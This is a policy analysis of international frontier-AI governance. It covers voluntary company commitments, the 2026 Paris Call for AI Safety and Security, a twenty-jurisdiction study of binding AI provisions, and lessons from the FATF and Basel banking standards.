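*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)* suggests that commitments also weaken as they spread. It scored sixteen companies that had signed up between July 2023 and July 2024. The six highest scorers, all with at least 66%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The first seven companies to sign did better than the eight that followed two months later, although both groups had more than 15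 months before the scoring. The study attributes this to the promises being a better fit for the first group's existing practices. A standard based on what OpenAI and Google already do may similarly be a poor fit for a smaller developer in another country.

The best evidence that the Seoul commitments have had a lasting effect is that lawmakers now build on company frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents. It made part of a voluntary promise a legal duty in the state where several leading developers have their headquarters. The federal government still prefers pledges. In September 2026, after a White House meeting, AI executives signed a new accord to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*,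 2026).

### The Paris Call

The most recent attempt is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026. The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new signatories, so the three governments probably joined late, but Sakana's absence has no obvious explanation.

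The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a shared public collection of testing tools and results. Developers will build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and everyone will work on sharing warnings about serious incidents.

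The declaration contains clear escape clauses. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and on incidents the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French group CeSIA thinks it lacks teeth. It also has no deadlines or penalties. The need for verification appears in the French and Dutch copies but not in the Canadian one.

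The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Mistral signed, despite being on METR's list of companies that had not published the framework they promised in Seoul. Britain has further plans for international AI standards and wants to take them to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

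The strongest promise in the text is "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but national authorities have established or recognised those standards, so how much it requires depends on each country's existing rules.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

The most detailed evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who examined rules for general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and territories, plus the EU itself. None had a frontier developer on 30 July 2026, when the study closed. France and Canada qualified because, on outside estimates, Mistral and Cohere had used too little compute to count as frontier developers. The team chose cases from nine regions, partly based on which languages its members could read, then scored each case on factors such as economic weight and diplomacy to check that the sample was varied. The sample is not random, so its percentages do not apply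 to all middle powers.

The team read the original texts rather than summaries and counted individual provisions, which is more informative than counting laws. It looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, ways to test models, prohibitions along with ways to detect breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. It found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 85 of these provisions, or 22%, were in binding law.

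| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | AI Act, including duties on developers of the most capable models |
| Brazil | 18 | Criminal law, courts and elections |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Online safety and crime, with no duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| South Korea | 8 | General AI law that also reaches developers |
| Australia, Canada, India, Peru, Singapore, Taiwan and a financial free zone in Dubai | 21 together | Various, including online safety and criminal law |
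| Chile, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Switzerland and the UAE's federal government | 0 of their own | EU law binds France and Germany |

The binding duties rarely apply to the companies that build the models. Of 136 provisions on testing, six are binding, and only two of those require a developer to have its model evaluated: one in the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, but the detailed findings contradict this and are more convincing because they cite the South Korean article. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

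Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them. Most of the governments that signed the Paris Call therefore have no binding standard they could use to demand "strict compliance" from developers. The AI Act applies in Finland, France and the Netherlands, but Britain, Canada and Japan have no equivalent. The study did not cover Bahrain, Norway or Sierra Leone.

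Guidance that isn't legally binding can also change behaviour, though. Japan has no binding law in this area, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. Schwab and colleagues coded what texts require, not what companies do, so they could learn this only from experts. Their figures probably understate the force of rules in countries where regulators have close relationships with companies. Foreign AI developers without a local licence have less reason to follow such guidance.

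### How much countries have followed the EU

Many governments have followed the EU's choice of subjects but not its treatment of general-purpose models. Apart from South Korea, those that borrowed from the AI Act took its category of high-risk systems, which depends on what people use an AI system for. None adopted by name its separate category for general-purpose models. The finding that governments cover similar subjects also needs some caution, because the team based its categories partly on the AI Act and the Hiroshima Process.

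South Korea came closest to copying the EU's approach to models, but with a higher threshold. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can argue otherwise. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model must also be state of the art and pose a sufficiently severe risk. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would therefore face the EU's strictest duties but not South Korea's.

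Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with comparable duties for developers, but none has become law. Brazil's bill has been before its legislature for more than three years. If all four countries passed their bills, the EU would look much more influential.

The EU has made its own example less persuasive by postponing its rules for high-risk systems. These are the rules other countries have been most willing to borrow, and legislators there will now have to wait to see how well the rules work in practice. Opponents of a strict bill in Brazil or Kenya can also point out that Europe was not ready to apply its own rules. The delay matters less for frontier models, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk are already in force.

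### Why financial standards spread further

Small groups have written standards that much of the world follows. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and its remit later grew to include terrorist financing. The FATF assesses countries' laws and practice and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses, which can include countries that never joined the group or agreed to its standards. Banks then treat dealings with a listed country as riskier, so its companies may face more checks, pay more or lose their accounts.

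The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, by contrast, agrees standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold against losses, and national regulators then apply them to the banks they supervise. Brookings cites both bodies as models for AI because their standards were not voluntary in practice. It dates the committee to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, but central bank governors founded it in 1974, and the reforms that followed the crisis were a later set of its standards, Basel III. The correct date makes the precedent less encouraging, because the committee had decades to develop its methods before it wrote Basel III.

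Basel standards also give regulators something definite to check. Under Basel III, a bank must hold top-quality capital equal to at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. A bank with a risk-weighted total of $200 billion needs at least $9 billion of this capital. AI has no comparable figure. British and American testers measured how far Kimi K3 could get in a simulated cyberattack, but there is no agreed standard for whether a model with that result is safe to release.

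| Condition for enforcement | Finance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders need something that members control | Access to international banking | Yes, chips and frontier models, though mainly under American control |
| Companies can apply the penalty | Banks check customers and payments | Partly, since chip exporters and data centres already check some customers |
| A clear requirement | Capital ratios | No agreed pass mark for dangerous abilities |
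| National authorities with legal powers | Banking regulators | Mainly the EU, since most testing institutes can only advise |
| Reviews of whether countries comply | FATF assessments | None |

In AI, allies' greatest strength in enforcing standards is their ability to impose penalties. The American rule on overseas data centres already requires exporters to find out who will use advanced chips, much as banks have to know their customers. But allies have no agreed standard for deciding who deserves a penalty. Without one, a restriction on chips or models will look to other countries like a trade measure or a sudden political decision, as the June order on Anthropic's models did.

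The United States is also harder to replace in AI than any single member of most standard-setting groups. Norway and Canada can sign the Paris Call, but they cannot cut off anyone's access to Nvidia's chips. The EU can threaten to close its market, but a developer might respond by offering Europeans an older model. Hassabis's proposal at Évian for an American-led standards body would help only if Washington accepted the same tests for American companies as for foreign ones.

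Allies can fill some of these gaps without Washington. Schwab and colleagues argue that the quickest improvement would be to attach consequences to the evaluations governments already carry out. Public purchasing is one way, because a government can set conditions for its suppliers without regulating the whole industry. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires checks before a system goes into use and again after a major model update.
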